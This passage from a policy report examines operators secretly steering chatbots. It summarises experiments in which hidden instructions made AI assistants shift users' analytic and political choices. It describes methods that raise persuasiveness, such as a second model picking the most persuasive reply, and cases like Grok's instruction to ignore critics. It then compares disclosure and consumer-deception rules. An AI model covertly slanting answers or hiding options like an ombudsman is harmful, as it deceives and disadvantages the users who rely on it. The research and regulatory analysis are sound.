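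The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend expanding or ending the service when the agent favoured that course. If the agent's lean had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), so the result missed the usual 5% threshold. The trial had only 50 people, too few to establish this effect or rule out a sizeable one.

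The choice of method could also affect the recommendation indirectly. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before it would expand the service, and different methods could put the estimate above or below that threshold. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's randomly assigned leans on method alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and not part of the registered plan, so it carries less weight than the 86% figure. If it holds up, an operator could steer a conclusion by influencing the choice of method, without giving an opinion on the conclusion itself.

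Researchers register their plans in advance so that they can't see the data and then choose whichever analysis looks best. This study was registered after the first 17 participants, about a third of the total, had started. That weakness is minor for the main result, since no plausible choice of analysis would produce a 72-point gap if there were no effect, but it matters more for the borderline results.

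The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and none suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views. An analyst might not mention the agent simply because the argument seemed sound regardless of who made it, so the 15% doesn't measure how many noticed the influence. Turner concludes only that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully reveal its influence. Regulators who relied on user complaints might therefore be slow to discover slanted answers.

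The analysts also had good reason to trust the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A steered assistant can improve most of a person's work while biasing the part that depends on judgement.

The lean remains even without the hidden instruction. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many organisations used that model, they would tend to make the same judgement calls, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

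The trial is limited evidence about media. It used one task with invented data, the analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the stakes were low and the choices nearly free of values. Lasser expects people to resist more when a task matters to them or when the lean conflicts with their own. Far more people have settled opinions on taxes than on how to weight farms.

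Another experiment, published in September 2026 by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, is closer to the commercial steering a customer might meet. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 people rated their options before and after talking to an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers were secretly set up to promote a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones.

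In the financial decisions, 97.5% of people with a neutral adviser called it helpful, compared with 86.8% of those with a steered adviser and 78.9% of those whose steered adviser also used established influence tactics. Users noticed something, but far too little to protect them. Unlike the choices in Anthropic's trial, these decisions were designed to have a best answer, so the steered advisers worked against users' interests as well as influencing them.

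### Experiments on political opinion

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three were GPT-3.5, and hidden text added to each message supplied the slant. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then discussed their budget with the chatbot and revised it.

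Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the chatbot's political side, even when it opposed their own. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who got the liberal version added 5.0 points to education and took 6.6 from public safety. These are average changes from participants' first budgets to their last, and Fisher and colleagues found that nearly all of them differed significantly from the changes in the neutral group.

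Results were less consistent in the other task, where people learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, the liberal version of the chatbot reduced support in both parties, while the conservative version raised it only among Democrats, probably because Republicans already agreed. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version reduced support in both parties, but the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral version had itself moved people in a liberal direction, even though it declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a standard political test.

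The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative one talked about the safety of citizens and support for veterans, and the liberal one about a more equitable society. News is also often slanted by what it emphasises, and a check for false statements would miss this kind of slant.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model had instructions to persuade the person of a set position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and afterwards. On average, the conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with having no persuasive conversation.

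The experiments separated the effect of the prompt from that of training. A basic prompt, little more than an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.34 points. A prompt with an instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Prompts based on some well-known theories of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic one.

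The most effective post-training method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The selection would not appear in the chatbot's system prompt. Training a model to copy successful conversations had no significant effect.

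| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Second model picks the replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Second model picks the replies (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.43 |

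The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most relevant to regulation. Both versions had the same instruction, yet the difference between them was larger than that between a good prompt and a basic one. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute it to changes in OpenAI's post-training, which outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI may not have intended to make the model more persuasive. But when the newer version tried to persuade, the share of its claims rated accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower.

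Across the experiments, changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% with other prompts. When the researchers combined the most effective settings, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Falsehoods did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more convincing. The number of claims mattered more, which suggests that an operator could persuade people effectively with true but one-sided material.

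A month after people's conversations with GPT-4o, the researchers found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects.

### What the laboratory leaves out

These experiments paid people to take part. Hackenburg's participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, and most kept going, so the conversations evidently held their interest. But they had signed up for a study that gave them a political subject to discuss. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations on their own, and cite early research suggesting that it is hard to get people to do so outside a study.

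The experimental instructions were also unusually forceful. A model told to convince someone of a position will press it for the whole conversation, while a hidden line about taxes matters only when the user asks about tax, perhaps in a single question. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared persuasion with no persuasion, whereas measuring the effect of a slant requires comparing slanted answers with fair ones. Fisher and colleagues made that comparison, but with 299 people and a model that is now very old.

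Everyday influence could also be greater than these figures suggest. Someone may consult the same chatbot every day for years, and neither experiment measured whether small shifts add up over time. Other news and other people may cancel them out, or the user may come to rely on the chatbot more. A one-point shift would be trivial for any one person but could matter in a close election if a chatbot had tens of millions of users.

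There is some evidence that traditional media affects votes. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Neither of the chatbot experiments measured voting. Their results justify concern that chatbots could steer large numbers of people, but they do not show that chatbots already sway the public as much as a partisan television channel does.

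It is also unclear whether telling people about a slant protects them from it. In Fisher's experiment, 54% of those who got a slanted chatbot recognised its bias, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest. This is weak evidence against warning labels, because these people spotted the bias on their own and researchers asked them about it only after the conversations. They may also have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit of noticing the bias, and with about 50 such people in each party, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

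People who said they knew more than most about AI seemed somewhat less susceptible on a few measures. Fisher and colleagues take this as a reason to educate users, though they describe the finding as a hypothesis to test. It is also in some tension with Anthropic's trial, where professional experience gave no reliable protection.

A proper test of warnings would tell a random half of users beforehand, for example, that "this assistant has instructions to oppose higher taxes", and compare how much each half changed their minds. It would also need to use realistic warnings, since a notice on a settings page is unlikely to have the same effect as a sentence above the answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest changing the assistant instead, by having it give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering its own. They have not yet shown that either change works.

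## Rules requiring disclosure of instructions and tuning

American broadcasters have long had to disclose sponsorship to their audiences. Under the Communications Act, a station that accepts money, or anything else of value, in return for airing particular material must announce during the broadcast that the material is sponsored and name the sponsor. The material can still be as one-sided as the sponsor likes.

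### Who paid and who owns

In April 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, received an anonymous complaint about Sinclair, one of the country's biggest owners of television stations. The complaint alleged that the Huntsman Cancer Institute was paying for favourable coverage, according to CommLawBlog's *A Proposed Fine of $13.4M for Undisclosed Sponsored Content* (2018). Sinclair did have a paid arrangement, and Butts's *FCC Levies $48M Fine Against Sinclair* reports more than 1,700 broadcasts. Some ran inside the local news and looked like the station's own reporting, others were 30-minute programmes, and none named the true sponsor.

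The FCC proposed fining Sinclair $13.4 million in December 2017, and the company settled in May 2020. The FCC's *Commission Adopts Order and Enters into Consent Decree with Sinclair Broadcast Group* records a $48 million penalty, a four-year compliance plan and an admission that Sinclair had broken the sponsorship rules. Multichannel News' *FCC Releases $48 Million Sinclair Consent Decree* attributes only about $13 million of the penalty to the hidden sponsorship. The rest settled two other investigations. Two FCC commissioners thought the terms too soft and, as Poynter (2020) reports, objected that Sinclair did not have to admit breaking the rules willfully.

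Nobody could have spotted the sponsorship by watching the news. The FCC learned of it from a tip, and four years passed before Sinclair paid. But the FCC only had to prove that money had changed hands, which was fairly simple. It didn't have to decide whether the stories about cancer treatment were biased.

The rule is also limited because it applies only when someone has paid. If Sinclair's executives had admired the institute and ordered the same stories without being paid, they would not have had to make an announcement to viewers. A chatbot version would apply if a lobby group paid a bank to have the bank's assistant argue against higher taxes, but not if the bank wrote that instruction for its own reasons. There is no sign that an outsider paid for the instructions found at xAI or WhatsApp.

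Media ownership rules apply to broadcasters and news providers regardless of the stories they run. US stations must report their owners to the FCC, and the European Media Freedom Act requires news providers to name any owners, including states, that can influence how they operate. Knowing the owner gives the audience a reason to be wary of certain coverage, but no information about what the owner has ordered. Elon Musk's control of xAI was already public knowledge when Grok was instructed to ignore sources critical of him. Ownership disclosure would be more useful for a chatbot with an obscure backer, such as a news assistant that a foreign government funds through a private company.

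Since operators mostly steer chatbots on their own account, a useful disclosure rule would have to reach the instructions themselves.

### One instruction, five designs

Suppose a bank adds this line to its assistant's system prompt: "Do not mention regulators when users complain." A customer disputes a fee and asks what to do next. The assistant accurately explains the bank's own complaints form but leaves out the public ombudsman who could order a refund.

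Lawmakers could require disclosure in at least five ways. Each would expose this line to different people at a different time.

| Design | Who learns what | When | If the bank trains the behaviour in instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full prompt | Anyone can read the exact line | On publication | Nothing appears |
| Keep a public log of changes | Anyone can see the line, its date and perhaps the reason for it | When the bank adds or removes it | Nothing appears, unless the log covers training |
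| Deposit the prompt with a regulator | The regulator's staff can read the exact line | On filing | Nothing appears, unless the filing covers training |
| Commission an independent audit | The auditor reads the line; the public sees only the result | After each audit | The auditor may find it by testing answers |
| Publish a plain statement of aims | Anyone can read the policy in the bank's own words | On publication | The same policy appears, if the bank is honest |

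Publishing the full prompt reveals the most, if the published text is the text in use. xAI copied its prompts to its public repository by hand, and the line it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was never copied. A rule would therefore need to require that software publish each prompt automatically as it goes live. It would also have to cover any other text the operator gives the model. WhatsApp attached its instruction about regulators to individual help pages, and a bank could do the same while publishing a general prompt that contains no such instruction.

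A log shows when each line was added. If the bank inserted the line a week after the ombudsman criticised its fees, the timing would be fair evidence of motive, which the current prompt alone could not provide. A log also preserves lines that the operator has since deleted. It needs to show the wording, because an entry such as "clarified guidance on complaints" could be accurate without telling readers what changed.

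If companies file their prompts confidentially with a regulator, customers learn nothing unless the regulator acts. Whether it acts depends partly on which regulator receives the prompts. A financial regulator would see at once why a bank's chatbot shouldn't hide the ombudsman's existence from customers, but an office that looks for catastrophic risks from AI might overlook an instruction to do so. Prompts are often long, and a country may have thousands of corporate assistants, so staff would need software to find suspicious instructions, or would look only after a complaint.

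Lin and colleagues favour auditing. Developers would submit prompts before launch to independent auditors, who would check them for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. A prompt that met the standard could receive a public certificate. Otherwise, the developer would get a detailed report and advice on how to fix the prompt. The bank's line ought to fail as a conflict of interest. The bank could then delete it, and the public might never learn that it had existed, which is acceptable if the audit happens before any customer uses the assistant. But a bank can change a prompt in seconds, and a certificate issued before launch would not cover later changes, so auditors would need the right to make unannounced checks on the live system.

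A statement of aims describes what the operator wants the chatbot to do, regardless of how the operator achieves it. An honest one from a bank might read, "Our assistant explains our own complaints process and does not tell customers about outside regulators." Few banks would want to publish that sentence, which is part of the appeal of requiring such statements. They would rather write that the assistant "focuses on advice about our services", as WhatsApp did in defending its hidden notes. A rule would therefore have to list what the statement must cover, such as any subject the chatbot avoids to the user's disadvantage and any position it favours on contested political questions. Anyone could then test the statement by sending the assistant fifty complaints and reading the replies.

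A company can publish detailed principles for its model without making clear how it uses them in training. Anthropic publishes the constitution that it wants Claude to follow, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no reference in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The card instead emphasised feedback from people and from other AI models. A reader of the card could not tell how the principles had entered the training, though the omission doesn't mean that Anthropic had abandoned them. A rule requiring companies to disclose their aims for a model should also make them explain how they use those aims in training.

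### What European law already asks

The European Union already has a version of confidential deposit. Its AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it can meet them. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. The company may black out only what national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards.

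The Code refers to "the system prompt", although one model may run with many. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that a company must file the prompts for all its own products that use the model. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, told the model to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain loaded political questions, but the prompt for its programming interface, through which other businesses reach the model, had no such line. An official who saw only one of these prompts would have a misleading picture of Grok.

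Chan thinks the Code is unlikely to cover prompts written by business customers, because the model's maker cannot foresee them. If the bank built its assistant on another company's model, the AI Office's files would not include the line about regulators.

The timing of updates is another weakness. A company must update its report when something undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, such as a material change in the model's behaviour. Otherwise, it must update the report every six months for its most capable models. It then has five business days to send the new version, with a log of what changed and why. If a company edited its prompt as rapidly as xAI did in July 2025 and judged the edits immaterial, it could wait for the next six-monthly report, which might include none of the discarded versions. Chan, however, argues that the Code requires the prompt on file to match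 the one in use at all times. The AI Office could check this by comparing the file with prompts that outsiders have extracted, or by asking how the company prevents unauthorised changes. Chan's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the Code's text on updates doesn't clearly support it.

The EU's other relevant law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), deals with the effects of large online services. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT had become a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, fundamental rights, public security and users' well-being. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety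 regime* (2026) reports that the maximum fine is 6% of global revenue and that Grok is already being investigated under the DSA.

None of these duties requires OpenAI to publish a prompt, but they do give outsiders other ways to investigate ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to submit to independent audits, and that approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study the risks. Other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. If ChatGPT had an instruction to keep quiet about regulators, an approved researcher might expose it by requesting the right records, but would first need grounds to suspect it.

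It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission treats it as a search engine because it responds to people's queries, "including by searching the web". Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that many answers involve no search. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but not the messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should nonetheless assess the chat function, as a system related to the search engine. That seems right, since the same model writes both kinds of answer, but the Commission has not yet decided.

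Before the designation, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) warned in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* that chatbots fell into a gap between the two laws, because the AI Act concentrates on making a product safe before release and the DSA on supervising what users post afterwards. They also found that similar AI search tools faced different rules depending on whether they were part of a search engine or stood alone. ChatGPT's designation narrows that gap for one very popular product. A chatbot that has fewer users or never searches the web remains outside the DSA's strictest tier.

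Weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT across Europe. From January 2027 it will also have to publish a repository of its advertisements. So the old media rule about paid messages is starting to apply to chatbots in Europe before any duty to publicly disclose the company's own instructions to the model.

### Germany's rule for media intermediaries

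German law comes closest to requiring a statement of aims. The State Media Treaty of 2020 covers "media intermediaries", typically search engines and social networks. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes these as online services that select and present other people's journalism without combining it into an offering of their own. They must explain, in plain language and somewhere easy to find, the main criteria by which they choose and rank content, how they weigh those criteria and how their algorithms work. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s new media treaty demands that platforms explain algorithms and stop discriminating*, they must also publish any change to the criteria immediately. The duty does not apply to services below a threshold of one million monthly users in Germany, averaged over six months, which Dreyer and Schulz (2020) quote in their comments on the rules.

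The treaty also bars intermediaries from using undisclosed criteria to treat particular journalistic content worse than the rest, according to Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator for North Rhine-Westphalia. Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation appears to be such a criterion. If a service that counted as an intermediary adopted the same instruction today, it would presumably have to publish or drop it. It might have to drop the instruction even if it published it, because the treaty also forbids unjustified discrimination.

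It is harder to say whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary. One that searches news sites and cites three articles is selecting journalism much as a search engine does. When it answers from its training alone, it presents nobody's article, so the definition fits badly. Germany's media regulators have been working on the question. Oster and Busch (2026) prepared a legal opinion for them on AI in search engines, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*. The regulators' joint body, die medienanstalten (2026), published recommendations for changing the treaty that name ChatGPT and Gemini. iRights.Lab's *prompt, Ausgabe Februar 2026* (2026) reported that the regulators were acting against AI search engines.

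Even on a broad reading, the German duty would not cover the bank's line, which has nothing to do with choosing between news articles. Probably none of the three European regimes would cover it. The Code applies to the maker of the model, the DSA's strictest tier to services with a very large audience, and the treaty to services that present journalism. A bank's help desk is none of these, though the bank has an obvious motive to hide a regulator from its customers.

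### American proposals and AI labels

The best-known US state laws on AI transparency do not require developers to disclose system prompts. One California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and another requires makers of generative AI to summarise their training data. A federal executive order of July 2025 lets companies selling to the government disclose a system prompt as one way of showing that they meet its political requirements.

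A general duty to disclose system prompts is still only a proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups, told the Federal Trade Commission that requiring disclosure of commercial models' system prompts could be valid. They argue that the text already exists, so a company would only have to hand it over, not write an account of its own ideology. That is an advantage over requiring a statement of aims, particularly under American free-speech law, but the requirement would not cover post-training.

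Many more laws require a chatbot to identify itself as an AI. According to the German government's *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland* (2026), EU rules in force since 2 August 2026 should help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system. Some US states have similar rules, including one in California for companion chatbots. These laws address a different problem from hidden instructions, although people sometimes count them all as "AI transparency" laws. The bank could comply fully by putting "You are chatting with an AI" above every conversation and still hide the ombudsman from customers.

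### Security and trade secrets

Companies give legitimate reasons for keeping prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues list several, including the risk that attackers will use the text to get around safety rules or to write a prompt injection, a command hidden in material the model reads. The risk is real for some lines, such as a list of the exact signs of a dangerous request, which would also show attackers which signs to avoid.

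Secrecy is already a weak defence, since outsiders have extracted prompts from dozens of products and posted them online. Anthropic and xAI publish theirs and still run large public chatbots. Disclosure can also improve security. Chan notes that an unauthorised edit could remove an instruction to refuse help with weapons, so a company should have controls to catch such edits, and a dated log would help it do so.

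A rule could let operators withhold lines from the public where publication would help somebody defeat a safeguard, as the EU Code does, but require them to file those lines in full with a regulator or auditor. Somebody independent has to see the unredacted text because companies might label embarrassing lines as security measures. For example, a bank that withheld an instruction not to mention the ombudsman would struggle to explain how publishing it would help an attacker.

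The trade-secret objection has more force for small firms. OpenAI's business depends on its models, which nobody can rebuild from a prompt. A start-up that rents a model and sells, say, a tool for drafting leases may have put most of its work into the instructions. If it had to publish them, larger competitors could copy its product in an afternoon.

However, the instructions that matter most to the public seldom take much skill to write. "Do not mention regulators when users complain" took none. It is valuable to the bank only because customers don't know about it, and the law has little reason to protect such a secret. Germany's treaty requires disclosure of the main criteria and their weighting in plain language, and a chatbot rule could similarly require disclosure of the policy but not the skilled wording that implements it. Full publication seems justified for chatbots that many people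 use for news and politics, but excessive for the lease-drafting tool, where a short statement and a right of inspection would be enough.

### Whether anyone would read it

In a 2026 survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, 89% supported some level of transparency about system prompts. Lin and colleagues add that over 70% gave trust as the central reason. Participants cared especially about privacy and freedom from bias, and they wanted more or less control over a prompt depending on what it governed.

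The 89% figure is weaker evidence than some of its citations suggest. Public Knowledge and its partners cite it as evidence of "strong public support", and Lin and colleagues restate it as a claim that nearly 90% of users "demand greater transparency". A clear majority of the 109 participants liked the idea, but the margin of error would be about six percentage points even if the researchers had drawn them at random from all users. "Some level" of transparency also covers both people who would settle for a short summary and people who want every word. Participants didn't have to give up anything to support transparency, so the survey doesn't show that anyone would accept a more expensive or worse chatbot to get it, or would read the disclosed instructions.

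Most people wouldn't read the disclosed prompts. Some are as long as a novella, and a customer disputing a fee with a bank's chatbot is not going to read its prompt. Critics conclude that disclosure would produce little besides paperwork.

Cases so far suggest that a few outside readers can be enough to prompt a company to make changes. A handful of outsiders drew attention to Grok's political lines, Anthropic's covert limits and WhatsApp's hidden notes, and each company soon removed or revised what they had found. Ordinary users didn't have to study anything, but the process did depend on journalists, rivals or enthusiasts who cared about the product, and they tend to focus on famous chatbots. Nobody is likely to volunteer to read a regional bank's prompts, which is a good reason to have auditors or a regulator check assistants that draw little attention.

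Sponsorship rules also have an advantage over prompt archives, because the station must make its announcement during the broadcast, when the viewer needs it. Likewise, when the customer disputes the fee, the chatbot could add, "I have instructions not to discuss outside complaint bodies." That sentence would help this customer more than a complete archive, because it shows that such bodies exist. Anthropic already wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with. The case for disclosing political slant is weaker, since participants in Fisher's experiment who recognised a chatbot's bias shifted their views about as much as those who didn't. Disclosing slant may do more good by embarrassing the operator than by helping users resist the bias.

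### When the steering moves into training

A rule that covered only prompts would give the bank a reason to delete the line from its prompt and train the assistant to leave out the ombudsman instead. The published prompt would then be accurate but falsely reassuring, which is arguably worse than having no rule.

This is a serious problem for three of the five designs, but avoiding the rules through training is harder than it looks. An operator that rents its model may have only limited access to its training, and much of the known misconduct consisted of quick edits. A rule that forced owners to plan months ahead and involve a training team would at least end late-night changes and create more witnesses.

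To cover deliberate, lasting slants, the rules have to make companies disclose the behaviour they intend. The EU Code goes some way towards this by requiring makers to describe that behaviour, whether it comes from a prompt or from training. Chan suggests how officials could catch omissions. If a company tests its model for flattery, it presumably intends the model not to flatter. Its advertisements and its accounts of how it filtered training data are also evidence of its aims. If an official found that the bank's training team had measured how often the assistant mentioned the ombudsman, the official could ask what the bank was trying to achieve.

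A company could still lie, describe its aims vaguely, or keep sparse records. The Code requires signatories to keep certain technical documents about a model for at least ten years after its release, including detailed descriptions of its evaluations and safety measures. A rule for chatbots could also require companies to keep the programs that score answers during training and the guidance given to human raters, since an order to leave out the ombudsman would have to appear in one of these.

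## Treating undisclosed steering as consumer deception

American law already forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a regulator could act against some hidden instructions without a new rule requiring companies to publish them. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, released a draft explaining how it might do so. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, to companies that market AI. Under the draft, an operator could face a federal case if it secretly steers its chatbot against what users reasonably expect, but would face little legal risk if it steers openly.

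### From a broken expectation to deception

Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the three-part test for deception that the FTC has used since 1983. First, a company must have said, omitted or done something that is likely to mislead. Second, the customers must be acting reasonably. Third, what the company said, omitted or did must be material, meaning likely to affect what customers do or buy. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company fooled anyone, and the company's motive is irrelevant.

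In the draft, the FTC says the misleading claim is in the companies' advertising. It quotes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It argues that by selling chatbots as tools for solving users' problems, companies have promised "explicitly and implicitly" to give the best answers that technology and resources allow. The FTC also cites one developer's finding that people accept AI answers without further checking over 90% of the time, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The FTC concludes that people reasonably expect accuracy and have no reason to expect answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives".

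Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026), another law firm's summary, quotes the central sentence: companies that "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive consumers unless they adequately disclose it. The policy covers only deliberate design, so a chatbot that invents a court case by mistake doesn't break the law. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The same would apply if the developer acted for profit, under public pressure or to comply with a state law.

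The FTC considers the breach material because customers would be paying for and relying on a service that doesn't work as advertised and "by design, produces worse outputs". Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) quote and reject this argument in *Comments of Free Press*.

An operator can avoid liability by telling users about any other aim the chatbot serves. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and it must be more prominent and persistent the further that aim is from what users would expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and xAI's public repository of prompts probably wouldn't be either, since few Grok users have any reason to look at it. A bank that tells its assistant not to mention regulators would have to say so where customers complain.

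### The executive order and Colorado's law

The proposal came out of the Trump administration's campaign against state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months.

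The order singled out a Colorado law, claiming it made companies "embed ideological bias within models". The law did not require this, but it did require measures against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced the law before the FTC's draft appeared, but the FTC objects to the revised version too, arguing that it pushes companies to avoid outputs with a disparate impact (a worse effect on a protected group, whether or not it was intended). A company that changed its model's answers for that reason without telling users might be deceiving them. The FTC argues that Section 5 preempts, or overrides, a state law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers".

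The revised law doesn't appear to require anything of the kind. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that from 1 January 2027 it will cover automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It excludes systems not intended for those uses. Developers must supply documentation, and organisations that use the tools must notify the people affected. A general chatbot's answer about taxes or a war would seem to fall outside the law.

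### A secret partisan and an open one

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot with "We never instruct it to favour a party", but its system prompt includes the line "Present the governing party's tax plans favourably". The claim is false, and a reasonable customer would have no way of knowing. The FTC presumes that express claims like this one are material, which is sensible because a customer who wanted a neutral assistant would probably have chosen another. This would be deception under the ordinary test, with or without the new statement. The FTC would only have to compare the advertisement with the prompt, without judging the tax plans or whether any particular answer about them was fair.

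A second company sells "the conservative's chatbot" and says on its opening screen that it argues for conservative positions. Its answers on tax may be just as one-sided, but its customers get what the company promised. Moriarty explains that the FTC's legal analysis covers statements about AI models, not the statements that models make. A company could therefore offer a "woke" chatbot, provided it neither said nor implied otherwise. An impartiality rule would treat the two companies alike, while deception law would punish only the first. The second company's customers might still end up with a badly distorted view of tax policy.

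Most chatbots fall between these two. Their operators neither announce a slant nor mention political parties in their advertisements. The FTC's draft goes beyond ordinary practice here because it reads a promise of undistorted answers into a whole industry's marketing. Moriarty doubts that this reading will hold up. In *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray out hot fuel, FTC staff argued that merely selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to treat pure silence as deception because that would expand the idea "virtually without limits".

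Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy office, supports parts of the proposal but thinks the agency has read too much into slogans. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, calls phrases like "thinking partner" puffery, a vague boast that the FTC says customers don't take seriously. When an implied claim isn't obvious from the words, the FTC is supposed to show with surveys or similar evidence that people understood the words that way.

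If only express promises counted, however, a company could protect itself by promising less. A secret partisan line in ChatGPT's prompt would break OpenAI's published promise of objectivity, while a rival with no published policy could add the same line at much less legal risk. The FTC's implied promise would cover the rival too, but the agency would then have to prove what customers took the rival's advertising to mean.

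The theory also covers non-political steering. Moriarty suggests people might reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's. The theory also fits the bank that hides the ombudsman well, if the bank advertises an assistant that will "help you resolve any complaint". Section 5 bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and unfairness may suit the bank's case even better. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Losing a refund is a financial injury, and the customer could hardly have avoided a restriction that nobody mentioned. By contrast, Sayyed thinks an answer that someone dislikes for political reasons is closer to the subjective harms that unfairness law usually excludes. The FTC's draft takes no position on unfairness.

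### What the critics say, and the best replies

Civil-liberties groups want the FTC to drop the proposal. They object on free-speech grounds and dispute its account of AI, its evidence and its claim over state law.

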